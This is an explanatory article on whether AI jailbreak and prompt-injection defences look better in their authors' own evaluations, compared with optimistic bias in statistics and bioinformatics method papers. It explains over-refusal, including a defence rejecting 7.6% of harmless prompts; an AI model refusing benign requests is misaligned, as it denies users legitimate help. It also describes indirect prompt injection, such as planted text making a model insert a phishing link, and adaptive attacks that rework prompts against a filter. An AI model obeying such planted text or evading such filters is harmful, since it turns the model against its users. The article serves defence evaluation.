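# Whether AI Safety Defences Look Better in Their Authors' Own Tests

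## How AI safety defences are tested

AI companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. People regularly find ways to make the models misbehave anyway. Researchers respond with defences, which are extra measures inside or around the model meant to make such attacks fail. The people who build a new defence are usually the first to test it. The paper that proposes the defence and reports this first test is called its introducing paper.

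Papers that introduce a defence tend to report very good results for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates (the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves) near zero. The paper's own attacks, tailored to each defence, achieved rates above 90% against most of them. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that many defences looked effective at first and then did poorly on other datasets and attacks. When a paper reports that its defence stops almost every attack, how well the defence will do in someone else's test depends on many aspects of how that figure was produced.

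### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the defences against them

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user writes prompts to get round the restrictions on a model's output. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a series of steps. The attacker turns a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. The jailbreak has worked if the model's response to that prompt fulfils the original request.

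In prompt injection, the attacker may be someone other than the user. An email assistant, for example, combines trusted instructions from its developer and user with text from outside sources, such as messages, web pages and shared files. The model receives all of this as one stream, without separate channels for commands and data, so anyone who can write to one of the outside sources can plant an instruction in it. NIST likens the weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets attackers hide database commands in ordinary input. In Geng and colleagues' framework, the user wants a summary of a document to which the attacker has added text. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task instead, for instance by inserting a phishing link or an advertisement.

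NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct prompt injection" when the user adds instructions to override the developer's. Usage is not settled. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) treats a jailbreak as one form of prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues make what is probably the most useful distinction, that a jailbreak goes against the intentions of the model's designer, while an injection goes against those of its user, who is often also the victim.

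They sort the defences they attacked into four groups:

- Safety prompts add text to the model's input that makes the intended task harder to lose sight of, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Further training adjusts the model itself on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will learn to resist similar ones.
- Filters are separate classifiers that check what goes into the model or what comes out, and substitute a stock refusal for anything they flag.
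- Hidden checks rely on something the attacker presumably does not know. One of them, Data Sentinel, tells a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the text has taken over.

Commercial developers rarely rely on a single defence. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes how they layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one matters less. Luo and Han point out that research papers have mostly tested defences one at a time.

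### One defence through a whole test

A team might build an input filter, a small classifier that checks prompts before they reach a chatbot. The team trains it on known jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and then wants a figure for its paper.

An imaginary team testing a defence first needs harmful requests. It can write its own or use a public list, and here it takes a list of 100. Luo and Han used JBB-Behaviors, a list of 100 harmful goals, for their main experiments. As a check, they then used 200 goals from another list, HarmBench, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the first set.

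The imaginary team also needs a target model for its filter to protect, and the choice of model can affect the result. Luo and Han measured how far their defences cut attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, because attacks on those models often succeed when nothing protects them, so a defence can make a measurable difference. In their pilot runs on the strongest proprietary models, attack success was already close to zero. Their reason is sensible, and they later checked their recommended combinations on two newer small models. The imaginary team tests only on an older model, so its result shows only how well the filter works on that model.

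The team picks three published methods for its attack suite, the set of attacks used to test the defence. Each method alters all 100 requests, so the filter sees 300 prompts. The system refuses any prompt the filter flags and passes the rest to the target model, which may still refuse them. The team therefore repeats the whole test with the filter switched off, to separate the filter's effect from the model's own refusals.

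Something then has to decide which responses count as successful attacks. This is the judge: a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or (most often now) another language model. Xu and colleagues give the judge the response together with the original harmful request, and leave out the altered prompt, since the alteration may have disguised what the attacker was after. Automated judges make mistakes in both directions. For each goal the judge records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the attack success rate, or ASR, is the average. With n goals, where P is the original request, R the response and J the judge's verdict:

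ASR = [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)] / n

Suppose the three attacks succeed on 40, 60 and 80 of the 100 goals with the filter off, and on 1, 2 and 9 with it on. Averaged over the attacks, the ASR falls from 60% to 4%. The team could also report the relative reduction, which Xu and colleagues call the defence success rate. This is (60 − 4) / 60, or about 93%. Or it could report the ASR of the most successful attack with the filter on, which is 9%. All of these figures correctly describe the same two runs. The scoring rule determines which one becomes the headline result, how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal, and how repeated attempts count.

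Last, the team wants to show that its filter beats the alternatives, so it puts two older filters through the same procedure and gets 15% and 22%. The team again chooses how to run the test, this time by deciding which filters to include and how carefully to set them up. Geng and colleagues ran all eight defences in their comparison at default settings. A team that leaves the other filters at their defaults after months of adjusting its own may unintentionally favour its own.

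The evaluation design consists of the attacks, the harmful requests, the target model, the competing defences, the judge and the scoring rule. Changing the competing defences can change the filter's ranking, and changing any of the others can change its result, even if the filter itself stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of ASRs compare unlike quantities for this sort of reason. This can happen without bad faith, and each choice in the example has a reasonable justification, but the choice that should worry a reader most is that the team both trained and tested its filter on known jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues observe that many defences are designed using specific attack examples, and the existing collections are small enough that a defence can end up fitted to them.

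A filter can also beat 4% by blocking every prompt, which gives it an ASR of zero. Xu and colleagues warn that a defence giving only safe-looking, empty answers can pass for robust if testers measure only ASR. This failing is over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the rejection of requests that appear unsafe but are benign. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as tests for it; both consist of harmless prompts with risky-sounding wording. Even good defences can over-refuse. The most protective combination that Luo and Han recommend stopped every attack in their check on the model GPT-5.4-mini, but it also rejected 7.6% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, while the bare model rejected none. Defences against prompt injection have a similar problem, because a detector that flags clean documents keeps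 the user from getting ordinary work done.

### What the attacker knows and can do

All three attacks in the imaginary test were static, meaning that they were fixed in advance, regardless of the filter. An adaptive attack responds to the particular defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines static attacks as fixed templates that use no feedback from the defence, and adaptive attacks as those that use the result of each attempt to revise the next. An adaptive attacker would note which prompts the filter blocked and change them until one got through or the query budget (the number of attempts allowed for each goal) ran out.

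An attack can be automated without being adaptive. Many papers use a seemingly demanding test, a search algorithm that improves its prompts by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues object that researchers usually take the algorithm from earlier work and apply it unchanged, often with little computing power, though it was not designed to attack that defence.

Static attacks remain common because they take little effort to run and are the same for everybody. The eight earlier prompt-injection benchmarks that Geng and colleagues compared all relied on them. Luo and Han, who selected their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a specific defence. But they argue that choosing attacks to suit particular defences would look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources. Nasr and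 colleagues instead picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and they accept that their figures therefore do not rank the 12 defences against one another. A fixed suite is better for comparing defences, but a tailored attack is better for finding out whether one of them breaks, and it is hard to do both in a single experiment.

A threat model sets limits on the attacker by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST distinguishes between attackers who can only send queries, those who control documents that the model will read, and those who can alter the model itself. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the model's internal workings, to black-box access, where the attacker sees little more than the model's replies. Published threat models differ a lot in what they allow. Luo and Han consider a user with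 black-box access who attacks with a single prompt and no prior conversation. Xu and colleagues include white-box attackers but exclude anyone who can retrain the model. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power throughout, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, regardless of how much computation that takes.

The imaginary filter's 4% therefore applies only to the kind of attacker the team had in mind. If that was a member of the public who types one prompt into a chat window and sees only the reply, the figure doesn't cover someone who downloads the filter, reads its confidence score for each prompt and revises the prompt to lower the score. Chouldechova and colleagues would also include in the threat model what counts as harm and which harmful goals are of interest. On their account, the list of requests is only a stand-in for those goals, the judge is only a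 stand-in for the definition of harm, and both may be poor ones.

### Reproducible, robust to a new design, or secure

People who say that a result "holds up" can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the result is reproducible. In that case, someone else can rerun the team's code with the same 100 requests, three attacks, target model and judge, and get 4% or close to it. The figure may not match exactly, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. A close match shows that the team reported its result accurately, but it doesn't test the team's design choices, since the rerun keeps all of them.

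They may mean that the result holds up under a different evaluation design. Another group might use its own requests, attacks, target model and judge, and find an ASR of 5% or 35%. Even if it finds 35%, the original 4% could still be reproducible, and neither group need have made an error. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a new jailbreak that scores 65% on a system where an older one scores 40%. The new jailbreak clearly scored higher in this test, but the claim that it is better in general needs further evidence because it also covers attacks and conditions outside the test.

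The claim that a defence works can also mean that it is secure, so that a capable attacker within the threat model who has time and knows how the defence works cannot reliably get past it. Good results on other test designs do not establish this, because those tests may all use static attacks. No experiment can establish it outright. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken, and that the defence's authors should try as hard as they can to break it. NIST adds that an evaluation reflects a single point in time and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck would find.

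A defence can be useful even if attackers can bypass it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every filter they tried, but still call filters a useful if limited part of a broader strategy because filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

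## New methods in their own papers and in later neutral comparisons

Researchers in statistics and computational biology have spent years checking how well the results in papers that introduce new methods hold up. Their fields produce many new methods of data analysis, and the paper introducing one usually compares it with a few older methods on a few datasets. By 2013, hundreds of papers had appeared on algorithms that use the activity of thousands of genes to predict how a patient's disease will develop, and almost all reported that their own method performed better than existing ones.

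### What counts as a neutral comparison

That figure comes from Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*. They argue that tests in the paper introducing a method are useful for illustrating its promise, but that other teams should do the comparing. They define a neutral comparison as one that is the main purpose of its article, with reasonably neutral authors who choose the methods, datasets and performance measures rationally.

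The authors' neutrality is the hardest part to check. Boulesteix and colleagues contrast someone who published a new method six months ago with someone who has used several of the methods in consulting work. In practice, checking neutrality usually means asking whether the authors developed any of the methods they compare. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, points out that people who developed none of them may still favour one family of methods, so neutrality is a matter of degree.

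Boulesteix and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine, where small early trials of a treatment lead to larger ones. Nobody would accept medical journals that published only the early trials, they write, yet data analysis journals often treat well-planned comparisons as not worth publishing. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It classes most claims about a new method in its introducing paper as exploratory, meaning that they suggest conclusions that still need to be tested. Claims about existing methods may be less exploratory, because evidence about those methods already exists and the authors are usually less attached to them.

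### How often new methods win in their own papers

Boulesteix and colleagues screened the titles of 5,100 articles published in seven journals between 2010 and 2012 for work on supervised classification, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups. They found 55 articles that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones. None of the 43 concluded that the new method was worse than the others, whereas 5 of the 12 concluded that no method was clearly best.

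Only about a third of the 43 introducing papers claimed that the new method was more accurate in general. Another third or so reported similar accuracy with some other advantage, such as speed, and the rest said only that the method performed about as well as competing methods. The survey covers a single topic in journals that its authors picked, and they admit that sorting papers by the strength of their claims was subjective. Even so, it is hard to explain why none of the papers reported a failure unless authors or journals are holding failures back.

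Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods, and found none that presented its method as good but not the best. Most of the papers reporting the best performance used only one or two measures. In papers that used more than two, most methods were not the best on all of them. Norel and colleagues partly blame journals and referees, who make authors "judge, jury and executioner" by requiring them to compare their own method with others.

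The pattern persists, and it extends to machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class, such as fraudulent payments, for an algorithm to learn from. It covers 69 studies that introduce a new method, and all but one of them rank their own method first overall, although 41 of those 68 mention an exception. The only study to report no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one with a protocol registered in advance. That is a single case, but it is what a sceptic would have predicted. *Evaluation of data driven low-rank matrix factorization for accelerated solutions* cites earlier work that found widespread selective reporting in deep learning for the equations of fluid flow. It also describes badly tuned competing methods as a particularly pressing problem in this field.

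None of these counts can separate bias from progress. Researchers drop many ideas that don't work, so the ones they publish should beat older methods more often than not. But some will have won by luck. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that independently try the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it looks good. Readers see only the two favourable papers.

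The SMOTE review also found that a method that leads in one study ranks below the newly proposed method in every later study that includes it, so individual wins are a poor guide to how the methods rank. But the later studies were also run by people proposing their own methods, so they are poor evidence against the earlier winners.

*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a statistician's post on the blog Simply Statistics, suggests a way round this bias. At a genome conference, several speakers presented programs for matching short stretches of DNA to a reference genome. Every speaker's results table ranked their own program first and a rival called Bowtie second. The statistician concluded that Bowtie was the best. Each speaker had a reason to favour their own program, but none had an obvious reason to favour Bowtie over the other rivals.

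### The same pairs of methods, compared again

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, applied this reasoning systematically to measure optimistic bias, the tendency of a method to look better in the paper that introduces it than elsewhere. They chose methods for preprocessing data from a type of chip that measures DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at about 450,000 places in the genome. Researchers have to correct the chip's raw readings before they can analyse them. Dozens of correction methods existed, along with many comparisons between them.

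Suppose a team introduces method B and compares it with an existing method, A. The team wants B to win. Later another team introduces method C and compares it with both A and B. This team wants C to win, but it has no obvious stake in whether A or B does better. Buchka and colleagues therefore treated the paper on C as neutral about A and B, and also included papers that introduced no method. Their rule is looser than the 2013 definition, which would exclude the paper on C because its main purpose is to introduce a method. Boulesteix and colleagues had considered using such comparisons, but warned that authors who are busy with their own method may give the others too little attention.

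If a field is making progress, newer methods should beat older ones on average, so a high win rate for newer methods doesn't by itself indicate bias. Buchka and colleagues therefore used each pair of methods as its own control. They compared how the newer method did against the older one in the paper that introduced the newer method and in papers by people with no stake in either.

The 27 studies included 19 pairs of methods that were compared both in a paper introducing the newer method and in a neutral paper. The newer method ranked higher in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers. In the neutral papers, it ranked higher in 49.5 of 77 (64.3%), counting a tie as half a win.

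Many of the papers contained several substudies, usually testing different aspects of performance. When Buchka and colleagues counted every substudy separately, including those that covered only some of a paper's methods, they had 28 pairs. The newer method now won 136.5 of 164 comparisons in introducing papers (83.2%), so even authors who judged their own method better overall reported some tests that it lost. In neutral papers it won 408.5 of 667 comparisons (61.2%), hardly changed from the earlier count.

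The newer methods won 64.3% of their neutral comparisons. That is well below the roughly 95% they would have won if the introducing papers gave an accurate picture of how the methods perform in general, which suggests bias. But it is above the half or so they would have won if they were no better than the older methods, which suggests that they were better on average. Their lead over the 50% line shrank from 44.7 percentage points in the introducing papers to 14.3 in the neutral comparisons, so about a third of it survived. Nearly the same fraction survived in the substudies, where the lead shrank from 33.2 points to 11.2. Someone who picked the newer method of a pair because of its introducing paper would probably have picked the better one, but with much less certainty than the paper implied.

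Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically or assess the quality of the papers. They recorded only which method did better, so a tiny win counts as much as a large one. They give no confidence intervals because the comparisons are not independent. The same methods recur in different pairs, and several results may come from one paper. The 94.7% figure rests on only 19 comparisons, and pairs of methods that later teams compared many times count for more in the neutral figure. The papers also used different software versions and different processing steps around each method.

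A more serious problem is that the person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced the new methods and expected those papers to favour them. This person sometimes had to interpret unclear graphs, so the expectation could have biased the results in that direction. However, about 23 of the 77 neutral comparisons would have to change from a loss to a win to raise the neutral rate to 94.7%, and misread graphs are unlikely to account for that many.

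Such a drop could also have causes other than bias. Sauer notes that later teams may have less expertise with a method or may test it in settings its authors never intended it for. She and her colleagues explored these possibilities by testing two methods on each other's study designs.

### Making a method look better than it is

Other researchers took a method with no real advantage and tried to make it look superior, using only the kinds of choices researchers routinely make.

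In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010) started with an idea of their own that had seemed promising but failed. They had built a classifier that predicts a patient's disease status from gene activity, and giving it information about which genes work together had not reduced its errors. They then behaved like a team determined to publish, trying 12 combinations of settings on each of four patient datasets and keeping the best. Next, they tried ten variants of the classifier and again kept the best.

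On a leukaemia dataset with 22 patients, the original classifier's error rate ranged from 15.9% to 27.4%, depending on the settings. The best variant reduced it to 12.9%. This was 1.7 percentage points lower than one competing method and 26.9 lower than another, so the size of the apparent improvement depended on which method was used for comparison.

Jelizarow and colleagues next took the version that had done best on each dataset and ran it on the other three. The table gives the error rates.

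| Dataset | Patients | Version tuned on this dataset | Versions tuned on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia (CLL) | 22 | 12.9% | 18.0% to 27.4% |
| Leukaemia (Golub) | 72 | 2.5% | 2.9% to 7.9% |
| Prostate cancer (Singh) | 102 | 7.8% | 11.5% to 15.2% |
| Breast cancer (Wang) | 286 | 34.2% | 34.5% to 38.4% |

On every dataset, the version tuned on that dataset did better than the versions tuned elsewhere. The gap was largest for the 22 patients, which fits Jelizarow and colleagues' explanation that error estimates from small samples are imprecise, so a variant may have the lowest error only by chance. They recommend testing a finished method on data that wasn't used to develop it. That corrects for tuning, but it doesn't help if the team has set up a rival method incorrectly, because the mistake will also affect the new test.

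Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies*, invented a prediction method called AINET by modifying an established one, the elastic net. They tested it in simulations, in which researchers generate artificial data so that they know the right answer. They had no reason to expect the change to help with the data they planned to simulate. They registered their plan in advance and found that AINET performed almost exactly like the ordinary elastic net.

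They then departed from the plan in three steps:

1. They altered the artificial data until AINET beat a simple standard method, logistic regression, under some conditions.
2. AINET was still hardly better than the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net from the comparison.
3. They reported only the conditions with few cases of the predicted outcome per variable, which gave a more favourable impression of AINET.

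Pawel and colleagues show how easily a team could justify this afterwards. It could argue that the remaining rivals already included a less flexible method, a more flexible one and one about as flexible as AINET. It could say that journals want concise papers, or that AINET was meant for small samples with many variables all along. The paper lists 20 questionable practices, from vague aims to rerunning a simulation with different random numbers until the preferred method comes out ahead. Many of these are harmless, or even good research, if the team reports everything it tried.

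In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) took the results of an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, and varied only how those results were turned into a ranking. They had nine options for which of the 18 datasets to include, two for the performance measure, four for filling in missing results when a method crashed, and four for combining results across datasets. This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations.

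Eight of the 13 methods came first under at least one combination, and four more came second. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, came third at best, even though it uses no information about the individual patient. Ten of the 13 came last or tied for last under some other combination. But the ranking was not completely arbitrary, since a model that used only clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations and never came last.

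No honest team would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a team that makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option most favours its preferred method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes from the original analysis. The choices of measure and datasets had the largest effects. One measure depends only on whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk, while the other also depends on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, and a researcher could defend either. In a test of an AI defence, the closest equivalents to the choices of measure and datasets are probably the scoring rule and the selection of attacks and harmful requests.

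These experiments show that false superiority is easy to produce, but not how often it happens, because the experimenters deliberately looked for it, which most researchers do not do. The survey by Buchka and colleagues is better evidence of what happens in ordinary published work, and the experiments make its result less surprising.

### How honest teams produce the same result

Jelizarow, Pawel, Nießl and their colleagues all write that deliberate cheating is rare. Much of the bias can arise because teams pay more attention to their own method. Buchka and colleagues write that authors who get a bad result from their own method look for a bug, but may accept an equally bad result from a rival method without investigating. Authors also know their own method better and are likely to choose better settings for it.

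Sauer emphasises what happens before the formal test, when a team tries out its method informally, sees where it fails and improves it. This is how development should work, but if the team later uses some of the same datasets in its paper, the published test is not independent of the method's development, even if nobody has changed anything since the formal test began. The imaginary team had a similar problem when it trained and tested its filter on known jailbreaks.

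The need to get published also puts pressure on researchers to report that their new methods perform well. Sauer cites an unusually frank comment from a preprint by Makino and colleagues, who had earlier introduced a method for analysing gene activity. They wrote that they had claimed high performance for it, as other such papers do, because a new method generally needs some merits to get published. The final version of their article did not include the comment.

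Readers cannot easily spot the problem from the size of a test. Boulesteix and colleagues found that papers introducing new methods used similar numbers of datasets, methods and measures to papers that only compared methods. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods* reports much the same for methods that analyse individual cells. Across 152 papers introducing methods and 130 that only compared them, the shares of papers meeting various design criteria were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.83. The median number of experimental datasets was five in the first group and six in the second. The tests in the introducing papers were therefore not obviously more careless. But two papers can have similar designs even if one team fixed its datasets at the outset and the other settled on them after seeing the results.

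Simulations leave even more room for this, because a team can generate new data with almost no effort. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that researchers don't want to use each other's simulation studies. It proposes a shared, growing collection of simulation conditions, where researchers would test new methods under conditions from earlier studies and older methods under newly added ones.

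A peer reviewer can ask why an obvious rival method is missing. But Pawel and colleagues point out that the reviewer cannot tell whether the authors switched to a different measure after seeing their results. They recommend registering the study plan in advance and hiding the methods' names from whoever analyses the results. They concede that registration is easier to evade in computational work than in a clinical trial, because a team can run simulations until it likes the outcome and only then write and register the plan.

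## Testing two methods on each other's study designs

The survey by Buchka and colleagues counted wins and losses, so it could not show whether methods did worse in later papers because of bias, inexpert use or unsuitable data. Sauer, then publishing as Nießl, and three colleagues investigated these explanations with a more detailed experiment in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023). They took two methods for the same task and tested each one on the evaluation design that the other's authors had used.

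Nießl and colleagues call this cross-design validation. Each method gets two results, one from its own design and one from the crossed design, which consists of the data sets, rival methods and performance criteria in the paper that introduced the other method. Borrowing existing designs left the researchers less room to favour a method through their own choices than drawing up a new test would have.

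### Choosing the papers and rerunning them

The experiment covered two tasks in biostatistics, sorting cancer patients into subtypes and finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. A paper qualified if it introduced a new method for one of these tasks and its authors had published working code in the programming language R that reproduced its results.

Nießl and colleagues rejected most candidate papers because of problems with their code. Many came with software for using the method but no code for reproducing the results. Others had dead links or lacked necessary files. The researchers did not ask authors for missing code, because the selection would then have depended on who was willing to answer. They stopped searching once they had two papers for each task.

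The sample is four unusually open papers from an informal search. This is a guess, but teams that publish working code may also be more careful than average, in which case the experiment would understate the problem.

Before testing the methods on each other's study designs, Nießl and colleagues reran each team's code. They used the original software versions where they knew them and, with minor exceptions, did not change the code, even where it differed from the paper's description. None of the four reruns exactly reproduced the published results. The rerun for PINSPlus, a cancer method, came closest, with a different figure for one rival method. In the rerun for NEMO, the other cancer method, two of the nine rival methods did not run.

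The paper on SFMEB, one of the gene activity methods, did not record its software versions, and its code contained a mistake. A default option in a software package sometimes replaced a score with 1 minus that score. The mistake had inflated some rivals' scores, so SFMEB's lead grew when Nießl and colleagues corrected it.

All four reruns supported the original conclusion that the method performs well, so the results were broadly reproducible. For three of the four methods, the reruns gave no evidence of worse performance on another design.

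Running a method on new data requires choosing settings for it. Nießl and colleagues kept the settings from the papers that introduced the methods wherever they could, and chose the rest before looking at any results. After testing each method on the other's full study design, they also swapped the data sets, competing methods and evaluation criteria separately to find out which affected the results most.

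### PINSPlus and NEMO

PINSPlus and NEMO both appeared in 2019. They group patients who have the same type of cancer by gene activity, DNA methylation, and levels of small regulatory molecules called microRNAs. Nobody knows the true subtypes, so researchers judge the groups indirectly, often by checking whether survival times differ between them.

The PINSPlus paper compared its method with three rivals on 34 data sets, each covering a type of cancer. It counted the data sets in which the patient groups a method produced differed significantly in survival. The NEMO paper compared its method with nine rivals on ten data sets, using two criteria based on survival and two based on clinical features such as the patient's age and whether the cancer had spread.

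PINSPlus found significant survival differences in 25 of the 34 data sets in its own study design, and its evidence for a difference was the strongest of any method in 21 of those 25. NEMO had a narrower lead on its own design. The paper's preprint, which has the same title, gives the results for each data set (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). NEMO found significant survival differences in six of the ten, more than any rival. But two rivals tied with it on one of the clinical criteria, and one of those two had stronger survival results on average.

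PINSPlus lost its lead on NEMO's study design. Of the eight methods that ran, it ranked fourth on the average number of clinical features that differed between groups and sixth on the average strength of the survival differences. It was also in the bottom three for the number of data sets with a significant survival difference, though it had done well on this kind of count in its own paper.

NEMO, by contrast, stayed ahead of all three rivals on PINSPlus's study design, with significant survival differences in 16 of the 34 data sets. PINSPlus was not one of those rivals, and it had significant differences in 25 of the same data sets. Each of the two methods therefore beat the other on its own design.

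The data sets, rivals and criteria could each come from either paper, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. On the survival criteria, PINSPlus came first in every combination that used the data sets from its own paper, and was among the worst with NEMO's data sets. NEMO's rank was more stable. It came first or second on every criterion in six of the eight combinations. It did considerably worse on only two criteria, and only when Nießl and colleagues combined the rivals and criteria from NEMO's paper with the data sets from PINSPlus's.

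The effect of the data sets is surprising, because both teams had taken them from the same public source, The Cancer Genome Atlas. The 34 cancer types in the other paper included all ten that NEMO's team used, and PINSPlus had found significant survival differences there for nine of those ten. Nießl and colleagues attributed PINSPlus's worse results on NEMO's versions mainly to how each team had prepared the data, though the teams had probably also downloaded different releases.

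The two papers prepared their data very differently. For breast cancer, they had almost the same number of patients, 622 and 621, but the PINSPlus paper used 363,763 methylation measurements for each patient, whereas the NEMO paper kept only the 5,000 that varied most between patients. For one type of kidney cancer, the number of patients also differed, at 124 and 183. Two papers can therefore both report results on "the breast cancer data" after giving their methods very different inputs.

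Other parts of the designs looked the same but differed in detail. Both teams compared their method with one called SNF, but one team let SNF form at most five groups of patients and the other up to 15. Nießl and colleagues found that the two sets of settings gave considerably different results, though neither was consistently better. Both teams also used the same test for survival differences but calculated its significance differently. The PINSPlus team used a standard approximation, which tended to make differences look more significant than the NEMO team's method of repeatedly shuffling the patients' group labels. In some combinations, this choice alone decided whether NEMO came first or second.

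### SFMEB and MBCdeg

The other two methods, SFMEB and MBCdeg, both from 2021, look for genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples, such as healthy and diseased tissue. Both teams relied mainly on simulated data, so they knew which genes differed. They also used the same score, the AUC, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen gene that differs above a randomly chosen gene that doesn't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

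The SFMEB paper tested its method against five rivals under 15 simulated conditions, and SFMEB had the highest median AUC in 13 of them. The MBCdeg paper used 24 conditions and three rivals. On that design, SFMEB scored below every rival in 17 conditions and clearly beat all of them in five.

SFMEB's score stayed at about 0.65 across these 24 conditions while the other methods' scores rose and fell, so its rank depended mostly on theirs. Its score was also lower than on its own study design, where its lowest median was 0.72.

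MBCdeg adapts an existing program that sorts genes into clusters with similar patterns of activity. Osabe, Shimizu and Kadota (2021), in *Differential expression analysis using a model-based gene clustering algorithm for RNA-seq data*, proposed using it to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The program typically forms three clusters: genes more active in the first group, genes more active in the second, and genes about equally active in both. MBCdeg treats the cluster with the smallest average difference as the unchanged genes, then ranks every gene by how unlikely it is to belong to that cluster.

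If MBCdeg picks the wrong cluster, its ranking is badly wrong. In the paper that introduced the method, this happened in some tests where 55% or more of the genes differed, and the score then often fell below 0.25, much worse than guessing. Osabe and colleagues discussed this failure at length. Their method did well under most other conditions.

Before seeing any results, Nießl and colleagues decided to concentrate on MBCdeg2, the version of the method that its authors had found slightly more accurate and stable than the other. On SFMEB's design, MBCdeg2 came last in 10 of the 15 conditions and second in four of the other five. Its score was extremely low in four of the 15 conditions, apparently because it had again picked the wrong cluster. At least 60% of the genes differed in all four, so this was the weakness that its authors had already reported. Nießl and colleagues also changed the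 number of clusters, the method's main setting, in the conditions where a different number seemed more suitable, but the scores did not improve.

Here too, the data had the largest effect. Swapping the rival methods barely changed either method's rank, partly because two of the rivals were nearly the same in both papers.

### What four methods can and cannot show

Three of the four methods did worse on the crossed design, which fits the pattern in the larger survey of DNA methylation methods. But Nießl and colleagues warn in the preprint that a "sample size" of four, with only one new design for each method, is too small to generalise from, whether about these methods or about research on new methods as a whole. All four methods had also started at or near the top, so they had little room to improve.

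The experiment also does not show which of the methods are good. Nießl and colleagues left out some results from the papers that introduced the methods, along with advantages that a ranking does not measure, such as ease of use. They might have found different strengths and weaknesses if they had chosen other papers.

Showing that even one paper was biased would take far more work. Sauer defines optimistic bias as a systematic gap between the authors' conclusions and those that neutral researchers would reach on the same question. A single retest cannot establish a systematic gap, so several neutral teams would have to repeat the study. They would also need to know each method about as well as the original authors did. Sauer points out that such teams are hard to find, because the researchers who know a method best also tend to think well of it.

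### Four reasons why a method can do worse elsewhere

The experiment is more useful for the detail it gives on why results change. Nießl and colleagues discuss four mechanisms.

A team can fit the study design to its method, either from the start, for instance by simulating data that match the method's assumptions, or after seeing the results, by dropping unfavourable data sets. MBCdeg's test may have suited it from the start. Osabe and colleagues simulated their data with the software package of TCC, a rival method that two of them had helped to develop. Such data would be expected to suit TCC, and they may also have suited MBCdeg2, which normalises samples (makes them comparable with each other) in the same way as TCC.

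Nießl and colleagues do not assume that any of the four teams tailored its design, though they cannot rule it out. They think tailoring is especially unlikely for NEMO, whose authors took the design from a comparison of existing methods they had published a year earlier. NEMO was also the only method that held up on the crossed design, as one would expect if tailored designs cause such drops, but a single case is weak evidence.

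A team can also fit its method to the study design. It is hard to tell when a team has stopped improving its method and is only improving the method's score on one set of data. The later development of MBCdeg illustrates the risk. In *Enhanced clustering-based differential expression analysis method for RNA-seq data*, Makino, Shimizu and Kadota (2023) acknowledge that the two existing versions generally do much worse when more than half of the genes differ. They cite the cross-design experiment as one of several studies that include such data. They then changed the normalisation step, called the result MBCdeg3, and found that it did best overall across 16 simulated conditions.

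However, these conditions came from the same simulation framework in which the team had found the weakness, and the paper includes no test on SFMEB's data. The improvement may well be real, since the new normalisation step was a standard one that had done well in earlier work when many genes differed. But under the hardest condition, MBCdeg3 scored only about 0.64 in 15 of 20 trials, apparently because it again picked the wrong cluster.

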